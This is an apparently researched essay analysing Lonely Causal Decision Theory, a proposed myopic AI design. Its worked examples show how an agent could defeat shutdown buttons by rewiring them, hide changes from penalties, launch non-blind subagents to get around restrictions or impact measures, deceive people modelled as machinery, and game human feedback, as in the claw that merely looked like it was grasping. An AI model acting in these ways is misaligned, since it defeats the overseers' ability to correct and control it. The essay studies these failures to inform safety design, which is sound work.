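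Shimi admitted that he hadn't thought of this case. His first reaction was that it was open defection, not deception, since the agent would let an overseer see the rewiring. Extending the example shows what is right about this reaction. Suppose a person who sees the agent at work understands the new wiring and, with probability 0.9, presses whichever button now keeps the machine off. The agent can hide the change, but doing so lowers its payoff by a further 0.05. The LCDT agent's prior is that it will leave the wires alone.

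| Action | Score on an accurate model | Score under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wires alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Swap them in plain view | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Swap them and hide it | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An agent with an accurate model pays to hide the change. The LCDT agent swaps the wires in plain view, because in its calculation the person will press "safe" regardless. In fact the person adjusts, and the agent ends up with an average of 0. (A different prior can prevent the swap altogether. If the prior gives even odds to leaving the wires alone and swapping them openly, the person in the altered graph is equally likely to press either button, and leaving the wires alone scores best.)

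The same table shows how correction could remove only the adaptors that developers notice, as Collman worried. Suppose developers catch the open swap and train in a penalty of 1 for it. The open swap's score falls from 0.80 to −0.20, so the agent's best option is now the hidden swap, at 0.75. The agent still has no motive to deceive anyone, and it chooses the hidden swap because the penalty doesn't cover it.

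Hiding a change may take no extra effort. Most machines have their wires inside a casing, so the easiest swap is often one that nobody would see. Shimi is right that the agent won't work to conceal what it has done, but that helps only where concealment takes work. In cases like this, there is only weak reason to hope that an LCDT agent's faults will show in training.

### Whether this is manipulation

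The person at the buttons wanted the machine off, reasoned well and pressed the button they meant to press. On most accounts, nobody has manipulated them. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do, and this person was already inclined to press that button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that manipulation differs from coercion because it leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way they reach decisions. Rewiring the buttons changes the person's options without affecting how they decide.

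Coercion doesn't fit well either. On one account in the same entry, coercion uses incentives so strong that no rational person could be expected to resist them. The person at the buttons faces no such incentive, but has lost an option without knowing it.

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) mentions a closer match, in which one person manoeuvres another into a situation with very few options. Noggle hesitated to call this manipulation. He compared it to herding cattle, and manipulation proper to riding a horse. But herding still works by changing what the animal does. An agent that locks every exit except the one it wants people to use is herding them. LCDT removes the motive to do this, because locking the exits helps the agent only by changing where people decide to go. Rewiring the buttons, by contrast, doesn't depend on changing what the person does.

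Deception is harder to rule out, because the person wrongly believes that the button is safe. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions further from the ideals for them, and one ideal for a belief is that it should be true. An agent that gives up reward to hide the swap is plainly trying to keep a false belief in place. The LCDT agent makes a true belief false by changing the world, but does nothing to maintain that belief. It benefits from the person's response, which is one condition in a definition of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues review, but it treats that response as a fixed fact that it plans around.

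Exploiting what someone is about to do isn't always wrong. Holtman gave the example of a football-playing agent that shoots into the corner it expects the goalkeeper not to protect. He thought this might count as deception, but Shimi disagreed. A goalkeeper at least knows the striker is trying to beat them, whereas the person at the buttons is relying on the label.

The rewiring is probably better described as sabotage than manipulation. If so, defenders can fairly say that LCDT still gives the agent no motive to manipulate here, but that distinction doesn't help someone who pressed "safe" and started the machine.

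### Protecting the link between a choice and its result

According to Collman, the agent has to assume that it can't affect other people's decisions or the impact of those decisions. The bluntest way to arrange this is to have the agent ignore all its effects on anything downstream of a person's decision. It would then gain nothing by swapping the wires or by pushing the door, which is downstream of the person who might open it.

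The ban would also defeat Hubinger's plan to have an LCDT agent imitate HCH. Whether the agent's answer matches HCH's depends on the simulated people who make up HCH, so an agent barred from influencing the match would rate every answer equally. Hubinger stressed that LCDT lets an agent influence things that depend on other agents, as long as the influence doesn't pass through another agent.

A narrower remedy protects only the equipment that carries out decisions. Designers could treat the wiring as delicate and have the agent score its actions as if the wiring stayed in its present state. Swapping the wires would then score 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, against 0.1 for leaving them alone. Holtman describes a similar trick for agents whose models list physical objects in a readable form. Designers add an imaginary barrier around the equipment in the model, which saves the expense of building a real one.

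This works for equipment that somebody has thought to list. But people carry out their decisions through switches, forms, bank accounts and colleagues, and an agent could interfere with any of them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide real settings into variables, and that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

Collman sketched a way to avoid such lists, though he had the burning kite in mind. He would add a node just after the agent's choice to represent the choice's predicted effect on what other people can do. He would then route as many consequences as possible through that node and treat it as part of an agent when applying the cut. This might cover the buttons too, if "what people can do" includes what their actions achieve. Collman expected the agent to conclude that many of its actions do almost nothing, and he wasn't sure whether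 such an agent would still be useful.

Designers can also penalise tampering directly. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes putting sensors, like those in a burglar alarm, around equipment that an agent should leave alone. If B is the most the agent could gain by tampering, the penalty for setting off a sensor is βB. With β = 200, even an agent with a 99 per cent chance of slipping past the sensors has no reason to try, because its expected penalty is 2B. An LCDT agent counts this penalty in full because a sensor isn't a person. Holtman worries that a clever agent may find an easy way to fool the sensors. If β is raised further, the agent may also build defences around the equipment that harm bystanders.

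The last remedy is to make the agent tell people whenever it changes something they rely on. This would help a lot in the buttons example, because a person who knows about the swap can press the other button. An LCDT agent has no reason to warn anyone, so designers would have to impose disclosure as a fixed rule. That rule would be hard to write. Nearly everything an agent does changes somebody's surroundings, so a broad rule would produce more notices than anyone can read, while a narrower one would miss some swaps. Noggle lists flooding people with irrelevant information as a manipulation technique, and a blind agent following a broad rule could do this by accident.

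A notice is also a document, and an ordinary agent could word it to mislead. An LCDT agent has no motive to do that, which is an advantage, but it also has no motive to make the notice clear. If clarity takes effort, the agent will do the least that satisfies the rule, perhaps by putting an accurate entry deep in a log that nobody opens.

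## Creating new agents that are not blind

An agent can also affect people by building or launching a second agent. AI safety researchers call this second agent a subagent, though it need not take orders from its maker. LCDT governs how an agent scores its own actions, but does not apply to the software that agent writes. So a blind agent might launch a program that accurately models how its messages change people's minds and chooses messages for that effect.

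Whether a blind agent would create a program that is not blind depends on what the program is for and on whether the causal graph labels it an agent or a tool.

### The same program under two labels

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent's utility is the number of orders a company ships, in thousands, minus 1 if the agent launches a program. Without a program, warehouse robots ship 2 and the staff ship 4. The agent can launch one of two programs. The "persuader" only sends messages that pressure the staff into working overtime, which raises their output from 4 to 7. The "manager" sends the same messages and also schedules the robots better, which raises the robots' output from 2 to 5.

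Under an accurate model, doing nothing scores 6, the persuader scores 2 + 7 − 1 = 8, and the manager scores 5 + 7 − 1 = 11. An ordinary agent would launch either one rather than do nothing.

If the LCDT agent's graph labels the program an agent, the cut removes the arrow from the launch to the program's choices, and the LCDT agent uses its prior over those choices instead. With an even prior, it calculates as if the program had a 50 per cent chance of being at work whether or not anyone launches it. For the manager, that gives an average of 3.5 from the robots and 5.5 from the staff, or 9 in total. Launching the program would only lower this total by 1, so the agent doesn't launch it.

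Now suppose the graph labels the program a tool. The arrows from the launch to the program and from the program to the robots stay. The path also leads to the staff's decision about whether to work overtime, but LCDT cuts the arrow into that decision. In the altered graph, the staff ship 5.5 whatever the agent does, so the persuader is still a waste of money, but the manager is worth launching for its work with the robots alone.

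| Program and how the agent scores it | Don't launch | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader, accurate model | 6 | 8 |
| Persuader, LCDT, either label | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Manager, accurate model | 6 | 11 |
| Manager, LCDT, labelled an agent | 9 | 8 |
| Manager, LCDT, labelled a tool | 7.5 | 9.5 |

So defenders of LCDT are right that a blind agent won't build a persuader in order to persuade. But it will launch the manager if it takes the manager for a tool, and the staff then get exactly the messages the persuader would have sent. (How an agent tells agents from tools is a separate problem.)

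The "agent" label also leads to odd behaviour. Suppose an upgrade costs 0.5 and adds 2 to the robots' output, but only if the manager is running. The LCDT agent thinks there is an even chance of that, so it values the upgrade at 1 and buys it. It then declines to launch the manager. This is silly but harmless, and developers would probably notice it in training.

Path-specific objectives give the same result as the "tool" label. If designers mark the staff's beliefs as delicate, the agent ignores what the manager does to those beliefs but still counts how the manager helps the robots. This design also relies on the beliefs being stable. They may well survive an agent that isn't trying to change them, but launching the manager undermines that stability because the manager does try to change them.

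### Why the new program need not be blind

The agent could, in principle, build LCDT's cuts into the manager. This blind version would schedule the robots just as well and leave the staff alone. Suppose the extra programming lowers the agent's score by 0.01. In the agent's altered graph, the staff's output is the same with either version, so that small difference leads the agent to launch the manager without the cuts. It would do so even if that manager's messages drove half the staff to resign.

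This indifference also helps the defenders, because the agent won't put effort into giving the manager a model of people either. If it writes a scheduler from scratch, the easiest one to write probably models only robots. The danger is greater when the agent starts from a general-purpose system, such as a language model, that already contains a good deal of information about people. Restricting the use of that information takes extra work, which the blind agent has no reason to do.

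A very similar result appeared six years before LCDT. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied agents with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they require it to create new agents only if those are corrigible too. One design they examined tries to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. If nobody does, the agent gets its normal utility, U_N. If somebody does, it gets a utility that rewards shutting down, U_S, plus a correction that depends on its earlier action *a*:

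f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The correction makes the expected total the same in both cases, so the agent won't pay anything to change the chance of a press.

In their example, the agent starts a construction project and writes the software that controls the heavy machinery. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software which ignores the shutdown button gives a U_N of 100 if nobody presses it and a U_S of −1,000 if somebody does, because the machinery keeps running. Software that obeys the button takes slightly longer to write, and gives a U_N of 99.99 and a U_S of 0. The correction for the disobedient software is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, which brings its score after a press back up to 100. The obedient software scores 99.99 either way, so the agent writes the disobedient kind. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will not give up any U_N, however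 little, to make the machinery obey.

In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman said that LCDT's indifference is definitely related to this older kind. The older design adds a compensating term to the agent's utility, while LCDT cuts an arrow in the agent's causal diagram. Both remove some consequence from the agent's comparison of actions, so the agent has no reason to build a subagent that takes care over that consequence. Soares and colleagues note that their co-author Armstrong had another version of indifference that avoids the problem with the machinery, but it makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

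### Whether a blind agent would build a subagent to escape its limits

Some restricted agents have a stronger reason to build subagents, because a subagent lets them get around the restriction. Armstrong showed this in 2020 for impact penalties, which lower an agent's score when it changes the world too much or gains too much power. A well-known version, attainable utility preservation, measures power by how well the agent could achieve other goals.

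In Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), a robot moves around a grid, one square per turn. It earns a reward of 1 when any robot reaches a blue button, and each turn of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1. The penalty depends on how quickly the robot could reach a red button if it tried. The robot starts eight turns away from the red button and is penalized whenever it comes closer. A short corridor leads to the blue button in nine turns but passes near the red one. A winding corridor stays farther from the red button but takes 28 turns. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot takes the winding corridor and earns γ²⁸.

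The robot can also assemble a second robot from parts lying nearby and send it down the short corridor while the first robot stays where it is. The penalty still depends on how soon the *first* robot could reach the red button, which is still eight turns. This plan beats the long walk if assembly takes fewer than 19 turns. With γ = 0.95 and five turns of assembly, it earns about 0.49, compared with 0.24 for walking.

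This works only if the first robot gives up some control. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, that ability would count as its own power and bring back the penalty. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* gives an earlier example, in which the subagent walks into an alcove that lets it teleport anywhere, while its maker stands still and remains weak by the official measure.

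How badly a penalty fails depends partly on its baseline, the world it compares the present one to. An inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, while a stepwise baseline assumes the agent skipped only its latest action. With a stepwise baseline, the agent can launch a subagent and then do nothing forever. It incurs no further penalty, whatever the subagent does, because its own latest action is always to do nothing. Even the launch can avoid a penalty if the subagent is programmed to do nothing for its first two turns and act freely after that.

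| What the penalty discourages | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the world, whoever makes them | A subagent defeats it | It holds |
| The agent having too little power | A subagent defeats it | It holds |
| The agent having too much power | A subagent defeats it | A subagent mostly defeats it |

One reply is that the penalty can cover creating the subagent. A commenter on Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) pointed out that better versions of the stepwise baseline also look ahead. They compare what would happen if the agent took an action and then did nothing for some turns with what would happen if it did nothing throughout. If the goals used to measure impact include some that a subagent would achieve, this comparison includes the subagent's later behaviour, so the agent receives the penalty for that behaviour when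 it creates the subagent.

Armstrong answered that this would require a general way to identify subagents, which he suspected was impossible. The commenter disagreed, since the designers need only recognise the state of the world before the subagent existed. Armstrong's stronger objection was that the penalty for creating a subagent must be larger than the penalty for other useful actions. Designers who want any work from the agent will relax the penalty until the agent does something. A subagent can control its effects very finely, so building one may be the useful action with the smallest penalty. The commenter accepted that the relative size of the penalties matters.

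Much of this doesn't carry over to blind agents. Armstrong's robot builds a subagent because it would be penalized for acting directly. LCDT doesn't penalize an agent for influencing people. It makes the agent treat that influence as worthless, so the agent gains nothing by delegating it to a subagent. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that an agent under an impact penalty could persuade a human to act for it instead of building a subagent. A blind agent lacks that motive too, which is an advantage of LCDT over impact penalties.

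In both cases, though, the restriction applies to one particular agent. Armstrong's penalty measures the first robot's power, and LCDT edits the first agent's graph, so neither limits what a second agent does. In Armstrong's table, penalties on changes to the world can still work after an agent creates a subagent, because it doesn't matter who makes the change. Designers can't easily use this kind of penalty on a blind agent. They would have to penalize it for changes in people's decisions, and to respond to the penalty, the agent would have to count its effects on those decisions, which LCDT stops it from doing.

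### Agents created by accident

Hubinger would prefer to use an LCDT agent to imitate HCH, the adviser built from simulated people. Collman doubted that it could do this without creating agents. He argued that if a simulation answers every question as a person would, its behaviour makes it as much an agent as the person. Breaking the simulation into parts that aren't agents individually doesn't change this, he said, because one could describe a human that way too.

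Hubinger replied that an LCDT agent would try to simulate HCH "exclusively via non-agentic means". He thought this might be an advantage, since it seems safer than running agents inside the system, but he granted that it might be impossible to do efficiently.

Collman agreed that an LCDT agent wouldn't aim to create agents, but argued that it might create them anyway. For example, it might improve a large simulation piece by piece, using a kind of adjustment that usually makes a useful component more useful but occasionally turns it into an agent. The usual benefit gives the LCDT agent a reason to make the adjustment, and its calculation includes no reason to avoid the exceptions. If it does expect a component to become an agent, it has to treat that component's choices as fixed by the prior, so it can't work out whether the adjustment would improve the simulation or ruin it.

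The same thing can happen outside a simulation, even when the graph labels every agent correctly. Suppose the LCDT agent has to test a cooling system by making some computers run hot, which any demanding program would do. An automated trading agent is already installed, and writing a harmless substitute would take a minute. The LCDT agent counts the heat, which doesn't depend on what the trading agent decides, but treats the trades as unaffected by the launch. It therefore starts the trading agent to save a minute. Labeling the trading agent correctly removes the incentive to launch it for the sake of its trades, but doesn't give the LCDT agent a reason to avoid launching it.

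An LCDT agent could replace itself in the same way. It assigns no value to dropping LCDT itself, but it would still count any side benefit of a rewrite. If a new version without LCDT's cuts used less memory, the agent would switch to it.

### Passing the restriction on

Collman suggested numbering blind agents so that they might delegate safely. An LCDTn agent would cut its arrows to every other agent except LCDTm agents with m greater than n. (This is not the softer LCDT[N] that Shimi and Hubinger rejected.) A level-1 agent could then take into account its effects on a level-2 agent, but would still ignore its effects on people and on agents without LCDT's cuts.

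In the warehouse, this gives the agent a reason to choose the blind manager. If the graph correctly labels both managers as agents, launching the ordinary one still looks like a waste of 1. Launching a level-2 blind manager raises the robots' output by 3 at a cost of 1.01, so the agent chooses it, and it puts no pressure on the staff. Because m must be strictly greater than n, the level-2 manager ignores its effects on its maker and on its own later choices.

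The scheme needs more detailed labels than LCDT does, because the graph must also show which programs are blind and at what level. If the graph wrongly labels the ordinary manager as a tool, that manager again looks worth launching, and it is 0.01 cheaper. A level-1 agent also gains a reason to influence level-2 agents, perhaps by misleading them. Collman himself thought the idea probably wouldn't work. It also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents by accident, because being completely indifferent to one's influence on something and reliably avoiding creating it "seem fundamentally incompatible".

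Designers could instead penalise launches. Starting a program is a physical act, so a blind agent would count the penalty in full. In the "tool" version of the warehouse, launching the manager gains the agent 2, so any penalty above 2 would prevent it. But the company would also lose the better scheduling, and someone would have to define what counts as a launch. Soares and colleagues distrusted such penalties, including one for building new agents without shutdown buttons, because they expected a capable agent to look for unusual ways around the wording. A blind agent would have the same incentive wherever a subagent could do useful work on things. For instance, it might assemble the manager from small scripts, none of which meets the definition.

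Research on shutdown has mostly required whatever the agent builds to follow the same restriction. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states that subagents and successors must themselves respect shutdown commands. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) puts the preservation of safety measures outside its scope. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) comes closest to giving the agent its own reason to comply. It adds a penalty term to an indifferent agent and argues that, under certain conditions, the agent will avoid building subagents that nobody can stop. The agent has an incentive to protect its reward function, which contains the shutdown behaviour, so its successors keep that behaviour. An LCDT agent has no such incentive because it assumes that its current actions will not change its later choices.

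For a blind agent, the requirement would have to be a fixed rule that overrides its scores, and designers would have to decide how much effort the agent should spend obeying it. Soares and colleagues did not resolve this question for shutdown. They warned that an agent told to pass on its shutdown behaviour no matter what might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

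## Treating a person as machinery

LCDT protects people only where the graph labels their choices as decisions. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that models a human as a set of gears, none of which is an agent. Such an agent would deceive the human whenever that helped it reach its goal.

### One person drawn two ways

In another variant of the door example, the agent can push the door, which again works with probability 0.6, or lie by shouting to the person inside that the building is on fire. The person opens the door with probability 0.91 after the lie and 0.1 otherwise.

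If the graph shows the person as a single decision node, LCDT cuts the arrow into that node. With an even prior, the agent's model then gives a 0.505 probability that the person opens the door, whatever the agent does, and the agent pushes.

A modeler could also draw the same person as three nodes: perception, memory and movement. Perception registers a warning whenever somebody shouts one. After a warning, there is a 0.9 probability that memory holds the belief that there is a fire. Without a warning, it never does. Movement always opens the door if memory holds that belief, and opens it with probability 0.1 otherwise. After the lie, the door opens with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, as before. But none of the three nodes looks like a choice, so none has a label, LCDT cuts no links, and the agent lies.

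| How the graph shows the person | Score for lying | Score for pushing | What the LCDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision node | 0.51 | 0.80 | Pushes |
| Perception, memory and movement, no labels | 0.91 | 0.64 | Lies |

The two graphs make the same predictions about the person, so the designers could not learn which one is right from any amount of data on when the door opens.

Labelling only perception, memory or movement isn't enough. If only perception has the label, the agent can still use a drug that acts on memory directly. If only memory has it, an electric shock can still jerk the arm. If only movement has it, the agent can't use the person to open doors, but it could still plant beliefs if it gains from what people believe. Labelling all three closes these routes, because the agent's influence is then cut at the first part it reaches.

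A graph can also be too coarse. Holtman pointed out that a learned model may put vases, conveyor belts and people in one node. If that node has the label, the agent also ignores its effects on the conveyor belts and can't do its job. Without the label, the people are unprotected. Holtman suggested putting the people in a separate node, and thought that even imperfect labels would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

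### Inputs to a neural network

One commenter on the proposal expected LCDT to fail once an agent became intelligent enough. Such an agent might accept that it can never influence another agent, but still find inputs to some "biological neural nets" that produce what it wants. It could also treat its own future self as a few logic gates in a processor.

The reply was that the agent's model should record that it has split another agent into parts, and that the agent should still treat the whole as beyond its influence. This means each part should inherit the label of the agent it belongs to. In the door example, this would correctly label all three nodes.

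Inheritance works when the agent starts with a labelled person and then fills in the detail, but if the agent builds its model from the bottom up, there is no labelled person for the parts to inherit from. For example, a retailer's software might learn that a certain phrase in an advert raises Saturday sales by 4 per cent. Those sales result from thousands of people's decisions, but the model may never have represented any of those people.

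The same commenter suggested that an agent could use statistics to bypass the cut. If people did Y in 90 per cent of past cases where similar agents did X, the agent could value X at 0.9 times the utility of Y. The reply was that only a faulty implementation would do this, since an LCDT agent may learn the correlation but ignores it when choosing. That is correct as long as Y is labelled as an agent's decision. If Y is "Saturday sales", without that label, the agent still uses the correlation when choosing.

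### When matching behaviour makes something an agent

Collman's argument that a perfect simulation of a person is as much an agent as the person also affects which things need a label. Any test of agency based only on behaviour must give the same result for both. Collman thought it would make little difference if the simulation were only near-perfect. In his view, even a simulation built like the Chinese room would count as an agent. In that thought experiment, by the philosopher John Searle, somebody who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following a rulebook.

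So if a test doesn't label an accurate simulation of a person as an agent, it isn't inclusive enough to rely on for people either. Collman wondered whether there was an exception for simulations that only have to match the person on a narrow range of inputs, which might not count as agents even though a full simulation would. A program that reproduces someone's answers to arithmetic questions, for example, is hard to call an agent.

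The argument also applies to organisations. Suppose a bank lends money using a scoring program, a clerk who checks that the forms are complete, and a payment system. Each follows a fixed procedure, so an agent's graph could reasonably show all three as machinery. Under that graph, forging payslips to get a loan would not count as influencing a decision. Yet the bank as a whole may respond to offers, threats and bad news much as a single cautious lender would. If so, by Collman's argument, the bank needs its own label.

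Even with that label, the staff would still need their own, because an agent might flatter the clerk into revealing a customer's address without affecting the bank's decision about a loan. Labels for organisations also have a drawback, since an agent that treats a supplier as beyond its influence has no reason to place an order.

### Where the labels could come from

Shimi and Hubinger suggest that a learned model might tag agents without being told to, because agency is a natural abstraction, a concept that almost any good model of the world would end up using. Their example is large language models, which need some grasp of who wants what to predict human writing. When the commenter argued that any intelligent system would come to understand agents, one reply was that this helps LCDT, which needs agents to be easy to recognise.

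This is plausible for having the concept of a person, but less plausible for using it. A doctor knows that a patient is a person but still thinks of the patient's heart as a pump when choosing a drug. A model could likewise represent people well and still run a particular calculation on click rates or neurons. LCDT requires the label to be in the graph the agent uses for the choice it is making.

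Their other suggestion is to train the agent to copy how humans use the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People overuse it, for example when they get angry with printers. An agent that copied this would label too many things, which is usually the safer mistake. But people also make the opposite mistake, particularly with large numbers of other people. A manager who talks about "footfall" or "churn" describes human decisions without attributing them to anyone, and an agent trained on the manager's language would learn to do the same.

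A stricter rule would forbid influence through anything that counts as an agent at any level of description. This would rule out influence through the three nodes in the door example, which together make up a person, and through Saturday sales. However, training may favour models in which no agents appear at any level. In the door example, an LCDT agent that represents the person as an agent actually opens the door 64 times in 100, while one that represents the person as machinery opens it 91 times. If training rewards opened doors and can change the model, it will tend to select the model that represents the person as machinery, even if the agent has no goal of changing its model, because the selection happens outside the agent.

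Designers could train the model only on how well it predicts, so that the reward doesn't affect it. Training would then no longer discourage the labels, but nothing in it would favor them, because the two graphs of the person predict equally well, so the labels would have to come from a separate test.

### Testing whether something adapts

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on an icy floor, with cheese usually to its right. If experimenters start putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe will block the water, but it isn't an agent, because it won't change shape if somebody widens the pipe.

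Kenton and colleagues turn this into a test by giving every variable in the causal graph a second node, called its mechanism, which represents the rule that determines the variable's value. Experimenters change one mechanism, hold all but one of the others fixed, and see whether the remaining one responds. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism responds to changes in a mechanism further downstream, but stops responding once the variable no longer affects anything. The mouse's movement counts because the mouse adjusts to where the cheese is, but wouldn't if its movements made no difference. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure recovers the correct graph, including which variables are decisions.

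The person at the door easily passes the test when modelled as a single node. If the handle now locks the door instead of opening it, and somebody explains this, the person stops pulling it. For the three-node version, the result depends on where the graph puts the learning. If practice changes the link between memory and movement, the mechanism for movement responds, the test labels movement an agent, and an LCDT agent no longer has a reason to lie. But the graph might instead treat everything the person learns as new contents of memory. The rules connecting the three parts would then never change, and the test would label none of them an agent.

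Kenton and colleagues accept a similar result for machines. By their definition, a trained policy whose parameters no longer change is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. A thermostat is also not an agent unless the analysis includes its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. A person described over half a second, with their neural wiring treated as fixed, looks a lot like a trained policy.

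Whether a variable counts as a decision also depends on which other variables the graph includes. In one of their examples, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is made, and so whether its readings are correct. The blueprint is the decision when all three are in the graph, but the thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves the blueprint out. By the same logic, a door could count as a decision in a graph that omits the person, and an LCDT agent would then see no point in pushing the door.

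The test can fail in two more ways when the assumptions behind the proof don't hold. It can mistake a human and a robot with the same goal for a single agent, but this is harmless for LCDT, which cuts the arrows to its own later choices anyway. It can also miss a person who benefits from their choices only because somebody else adjusts to those choices, and the person it misses would be open to manipulation. Even when the test works, it requires experiments on every mechanism, with the subject aware of each change. That may be feasible in a software simulation, but it is hardly feasible for everyone an agent might meet.

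### Testing whether goals explain the behaviour

Other tests start from Dennett's idea that something is an agent if treating it as one helps to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats it as a device that follows rules of the form "in this situation, do that". The other treats it as an agent pursuing a goal, with some allowance for mistakes. If each explanation starts with a probability of one half, then

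P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the goal-based explanation gave to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the probability that the device explanation gave to it.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When it went straight to one balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device explanation was much more likely. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the route was hard to explain any other way.

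Given a long record of the person's behaviour, this test would probably label the whole person an agent, since "wants to stay safe" is a much shorter explanation than a list of every reaction. It would do badly with the three parts, labelling each one a device, because "hears what people shout", "usually believes warnings" and "opens the door if there is a fire" are all simple rules. Orseau and colleagues assume that somebody has already marked out the system to be tested, but in this example, deciding what to mark out is most of the problem. Kenton and colleagues add that a single yes-or-no choice gives the method too little data, and that it can mistake a lucky fit, like the rock in the pipe, for a goal.

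The result also depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, which is a problem for a label used for safety. People explain each other's behaviour in terms of goals partly because they can't calculate what a brain will do. An AI with an excellent model of brains might find the mechanical explanation just as easy. If the AI applied this test itself, it might recognise fewer agents as it became more capable.

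*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The score measures how much better than chance one can predict a variable that might be a decision by assuming that it aims at another variable, its possible target. For two equally likely options, a mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69.

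Suppose the target of the person at the door is to open it when there is a fire and keep it shut otherwise. If fires and quiet days are equally common and all warnings are honest, the person does the right thing about 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.38. But perception, which registers every warning correctly, scores the full 0.69 if its target is to match what people shout. A microphone would score the same. Any reliable component scores highly if its target can be chosen freely, so a threshold low enough to include the person would also include a good deal of equipment. For LCDT, including equipment is a safer error than missing people, but it could leave the agent unable to use that equipment.

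### Testing whether parts add up to an agent

The door example needs a test that connects different levels of description, and Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) provide one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They start with a detailed model of the parts and a simpler model in which one agent replaces several of those parts. The simpler model is valid if it predicts the same outcomes as the detailed one, both without any intervention and after every intervention that can be translated from one model to the other. The group then counts as an agent if, in the simpler model, it chooses rationally for some goal.

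Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a common design in reinforcement learning. An "actor" chooses actions, and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained only to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained only to predict accurately. Analysing either part on its own reveals no incentive to influence the world. They prove that the pair can nevertheless be modelled as one agent that maximises the reward. This is the same failure as in the door example, but in a system that engineers build, and here the test applies the label correctly.

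Whether a group counts as an agent can depend on how it makes decisions. In a simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens between them voted on how much to pollute, and the researchers tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. Under median voting, this cut the prediction error by 89 per cent compared with assuming that nothing would change. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the error was 9 per cent higher than under that assumption. So an LCDT agent might need to label a country as an agent under median voting, but label only its citizens as agents when one of them is chosen at random to decide.

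However, one of their results gives the wrong answer for the person at the door. Under that result, a group of parts can't be an agent in any interesting sense if the parts all follow fixed rules that don't respond to changes elsewhere and the simpler model keeps all the detail about what feeds into the group. (Anything is trivially an agent if its goal can be indifferent to every outcome.) Perception, memory and movement with fixed rules meet that description. The test can therefore identify the person as an agent only if the detailed model shows the parts adapting, which Kenton and colleagues' method also requires.

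### Choosing the labels by hand

Some researchers doubt that a better test would settle the matter. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can measure agency without first choosing where a system begins and ends, which variables to use, and what counts as a goal or as adapting. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that such measures show only how well a model fits a system. Hoel (2025) shows in *Causal Emergence 2.0* how to calculate how much each level of description adds to a system's causal workings. That might help in choosing a level, but that level needn't contain any agents.

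Designers may not need a theory of agency to protect people, though. They could label every variable that describes part of a human body, regardless of the test results. Path-specific objectives already work in roughly this way, since the designers decide what is delicate. The rule would cover perception, memory and movement, and it wouldn't weaken as the AI learned more about brains. It would still miss Saturday sales, firms and other AI systems.

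Labelling a person's body as a decision would also make the agent ignore the physical harm it causes. With ordinary LCDT, an agent that drives a forklift can count a broken leg as a harm, because the leg isn't labelled as a decision. Once it is, the agent treats the injury as equally likely however it drives. Designers would have to penalise the forklift's speed and position instead.

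## Influence through channels the agent's model leaves out

An agent can't plan to use an effect that its model doesn't contain. If its causal graph has no arrow from its log files to the staff who read them, it can't plan to persuade the staff through the logs. A missing arrow therefore looks as safe as one that LCDT has cut.

An agent's behaviour depends on selection as well as planning, because developers choose between agents, or between settings of one agent, according to the results each has produced. Those results include effects that no agent's model contained, so selection can favour a habit because of its influence on people even though no agent planned that influence.

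*AI Finds A Way* describes a 2017 example in which researchers trained a robot claw to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched from a single viewpoint. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The claw's program needed no model of the people watching. Movements that happened to look right got better feedback, so training made them more common.

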